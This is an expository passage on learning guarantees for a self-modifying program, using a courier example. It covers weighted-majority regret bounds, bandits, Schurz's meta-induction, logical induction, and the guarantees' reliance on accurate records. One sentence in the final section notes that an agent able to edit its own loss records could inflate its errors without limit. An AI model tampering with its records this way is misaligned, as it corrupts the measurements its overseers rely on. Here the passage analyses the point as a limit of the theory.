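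Suppose a courier has ten forecasters, who each give a probability that the next parcel will arrive on time. Each forecaster's score is their log loss, −log₂ q, where q is the probability they gave to what actually happened. The loss is one bit if q was 50%, about 0.15 bits if it was 90% and about 3.3 bits if it was 10%. The courier starts by giving the forecasters equal weights and uses the weighted average as its own forecast. After each delivery, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to the actual outcome, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

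The probability that this mixture gives to a whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the ten forecasters' probabilities for it, so it is at least a tenth of the best forecaster's. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the best forecaster's by at most

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

This holds for every possible sequence, and the limit is the same after a hundred deliveries as after a million. It also doesn't depend on what the program believes about itself, whereas the certainty of being well calibrated in Dawid's theorem does.

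### The weighted-majority method

A courier also has to choose routes, and it can't send a van along the average of ten roads. It can instead use the weighted-majority idea and choose a rule at random, with better odds for rules that have done well. Let N be the number of rules and T the number of deliveries. A rule's loss on each delivery is 1 if the parcel is late and 0 if it is on time.

1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
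2. Pick a rule at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total weight, and follow it.
3. Find out how every rule would have done on that delivery, including those the program didn't pick.
4. Multiply each rule's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number fixed in advance, and return to the second step.

With ten rules and 10,000 deliveries, the best η is about 0.043, so each late parcel reduces a rule's weight by about 4%. After 100 deliveries, a rule with 20 late parcels is about 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with 50. If both rules continue at the same rates, the better one is about 390,000 times as likely to be chosen after 1,000 deliveries.

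The proof keeps track of the total weight, which starts at N. Let L be the program's expected number of late parcels and L* the number for the best rule. At the end, the best rule's weight is e^(−ηL*), so the total is at least that much. An inequality due to Hoeffding shows that the total also can't exceed N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting these together and taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

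If η is too small, the program takes too long to abandon bad rules, which makes the first term large. If η is too large, the program overreacts to single deliveries, which makes the second term large. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two equal, and the bound becomes

L − L* ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For ten rules and 10,000 deliveries, the bound is about 107. If the best rule has 2,000 late parcels, the program can expect at most about 2,107. Dividing the bound by T shows that the average loss exceeds the best rule's by at most √(ln N / (2T)), which is about 1.1 percentage points here and shrinks towards zero as T grows.

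The proof holds even if deliveries aren't independent and success rates change over time. The bound also grows slowly as the program considers more rules. With 10,000 rules instead of ten, it only doubles, to about 215.

### When the program sees only its own results

The third step is hard because a courier that sends the van by road may not find out whether the ferry would have been on time. Learning theorists call this a bandit problem, after one-armed bandit slot machines, because a gambler sees only the payout from the machine they chose.

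The program can still estimate every rule's total. If it picked a rule with probability q, it divides that rule's loss by q and counts zero for the others. For a rule that it picks 10% of the time, it counts each late parcel as ten. This gives the right total on average, because the program counts zero for that rule the other 90% of the time. The correction also prevents the bias of the hot stove effect, since a small sample alone doesn't make a rarely used rule look worse.

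But the estimates are much noisier. The comparable bound on the expected excess is √(2TN ln N), or about 679 late parcels for ten rules and 10,000 deliveries. The program needs about 460,000 deliveries to bring the average excess down to one percentage point, compared with about 11,500 if it sees every rule's result. Adding rules also raises the bound much faster. With 10,000 rules, the bound is about 43,000 late parcels, so it guarantees nothing over 10,000 deliveries.

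### Schurz's justification of induction

Gerhard Schurz has used results of this kind to revive Reichenbach's project. He applies induction to methods of prediction rather than directly to events, and calls this meta-induction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his method predicts a weighted average of the available methods' predictions. A method's weight depends on how far its success rate exceeds that of the meta-inductive method.

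Suppose two methods have been right 80% and 70% of the time, a third 50%, and the meta-inductive method 65%. The first two are ahead of the meta-inductive method by 15 and 5 points, so they get weights of 75% and 25%. The third, which is behind, gets no weight. If the first method gives the next parcel a 90% chance of arriving on time and the second gives it 50%, the weighted average is 80%.

A mathematical proof shows that the success rate of Schurz's method approaches that of the best available method in the long run, whatever the world is like. The proof does not assume that the future resembles the past, so Schurz argues that it is reasonable to use the method. The method favours ordinary induction because induction has so far been much more successful than rivals such as fortune-telling, and Schurz concludes that it is reasonable to use induction too. If a fortune-teller started to do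 better, the method would gradually switch to her.

This avoids Hume's circle at the first stage and, unlike Reichenbach's argument, limits short-run losses. But the theorems cover only finitely many methods, and philosophers disagree about how serious this restriction is. An agent can't avoid it by including every computable method, because by Putnam's argument it couldn't compute the result.

The second stage has a problem that resembles Goodman's puzzle about grue. Suppose one method always predicts that the ring road will stay fast, and another predicts the same until midnight and the opposite afterwards. At midnight they have identical records and therefore equal weights, so their success rates give no reason to prefer the normal one. Later results will soon show which is better, and the theorem limits how much the program can lose in the meantime. But a limit on total losses doesn't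 imply that any particular prediction is likely to be right, and all 107 extra late parcels could come next week.

### Logical induction

A self-modifying program also has to predict consequences of its own code, such as what it will believe after another year of computation. Ordinary probability theory is a poor guide here because it requires every logical truth to have a probability of 1 from the beginning, even those nobody has proved. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues define a standard for a reasoner that discovers such truths gradually.

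"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in each of many mathematical statements, and a share pays $1 if its statement is true. A separate process gradually lists everything that can be proved from the axioms. The traders are all the programs that can compute their trades reasonably fast. A reasoner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

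Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. They prove, among other things, that the prices of any reasoner that satisfies it converge, and that in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly generate a series of provable statements, the reasoner also learns to give them high prices promptly, even if their proofs are very long.

The reasoner also comes to trust its future beliefs. Suppose it prices a statement at only 70 cents today, on the condition that next year's price will be above 90 cents. A trader could buy now and sell next year whenever the condition holds. If the reasoner kept making this mistake with new statements, the trader could earn unlimited profits, so the criterion rules out such repeated mistakes in the long run. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this trust, which is probabilistic and needs no proof.

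Putnam's construction doesn't defeat the reasoner in the usual way either. For each day, there is a statement that is true exactly when its price that day is below 50 cents. The reasoner can't price all these statements correctly, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 50 cents. Traders can't profit without limit, because their trades must vary smoothly with the price and so can't depend on tiny differences around 50 cents.

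All these results concern the limit, and they give no useful bound on how long the reasoner will take to converge. Even if its prices for the first million days were nonsense, it would still satisfy the criterion. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It learns to trust its own later beliefs, which is different from trusting a successor with rewritten code.

### What the guarantees need from outside

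The weighted-majority method learns from whatever losses the program records, so it can't correct errors in the record. Suppose the courier measures lateness in hours, up to a maximum of one, and each record may be wrong by up to 36 seconds, or 0.01 hours. These errors may make the program's own total look 100 hours too low over 10,000 deliveries and the best rule's total 100 hours too high. The true excess could then be

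107 + 100 + 100 = 307 hours.

The first figure grows with the square root of the number of deliveries, but the other two grow in proportion to the number itself. After enough deliveries, nearly all the possible excess comes from the clock. An agent that can edit its own records can make these errors as large as it likes. Logical induction avoids the problem by relying on a process that lists only provable statements, but a courier has no source that reliable.

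The bounds also compare the program with a fixed set of rules. Suppose the ring-road rule makes 10% of parcels late for the first 5,000 deliveries and 60% late for the next 5,000, after a bridge closes, while the ferry rule makes 60% late before the closure and 10% after. Each rule alone would make 3,500 parcels late, so the bound allows the program about 3,607. Switching from the ring-road rule to the ferry rule when the bridge closed would have made only 1,000 late.

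The program could add every rule that switches once between two of its ten rules, about 900,000 in all. That would raise the bound to 262, so the expected number of late parcels would be at most 1,262. But the program has to include these rules from the start. If it invents a new rule after 5,000 deliveries, it can't calculate how that rule would have done on them unless it can replay them. No bound compares the program with rules it never generates. Laudan's objection applies here too.

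Finally, the comparison takes each day's conditions as given, even if the program's earlier choices caused them. Suppose the courier and a rival firm both use the harbour gate, where a driver can wait in the queue or push in. The courier's share of late parcels depends on what both drivers do:

| | Rival waits | Rival pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| Courier waits | 20% | 60% |
| Courier pushes in | 10% | 50% |

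Each day, the rival does whatever the courier did the day before. Pushing in always looks ten points better than waiting, so the weighted-majority method soon chooses it almost every time. The rival follows, and about 5,000 of the courier's 10,000 parcels arrive late. If the rival had acted the same way but the courier had always waited, about 6,000 would have been late. The program has done better than the bound requires. But if it had waited from the beginning, the rival would have waited too, and only about 2,000 parcels would have been late.

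The program could discover this by trying each rule for a week at a time, which would give the rival time to respond. That works if the rival has a short memory. But if the rival became permanently hostile the first time a driver pushed in, the program could not learn from later trials what waiting from the start would have achieved.
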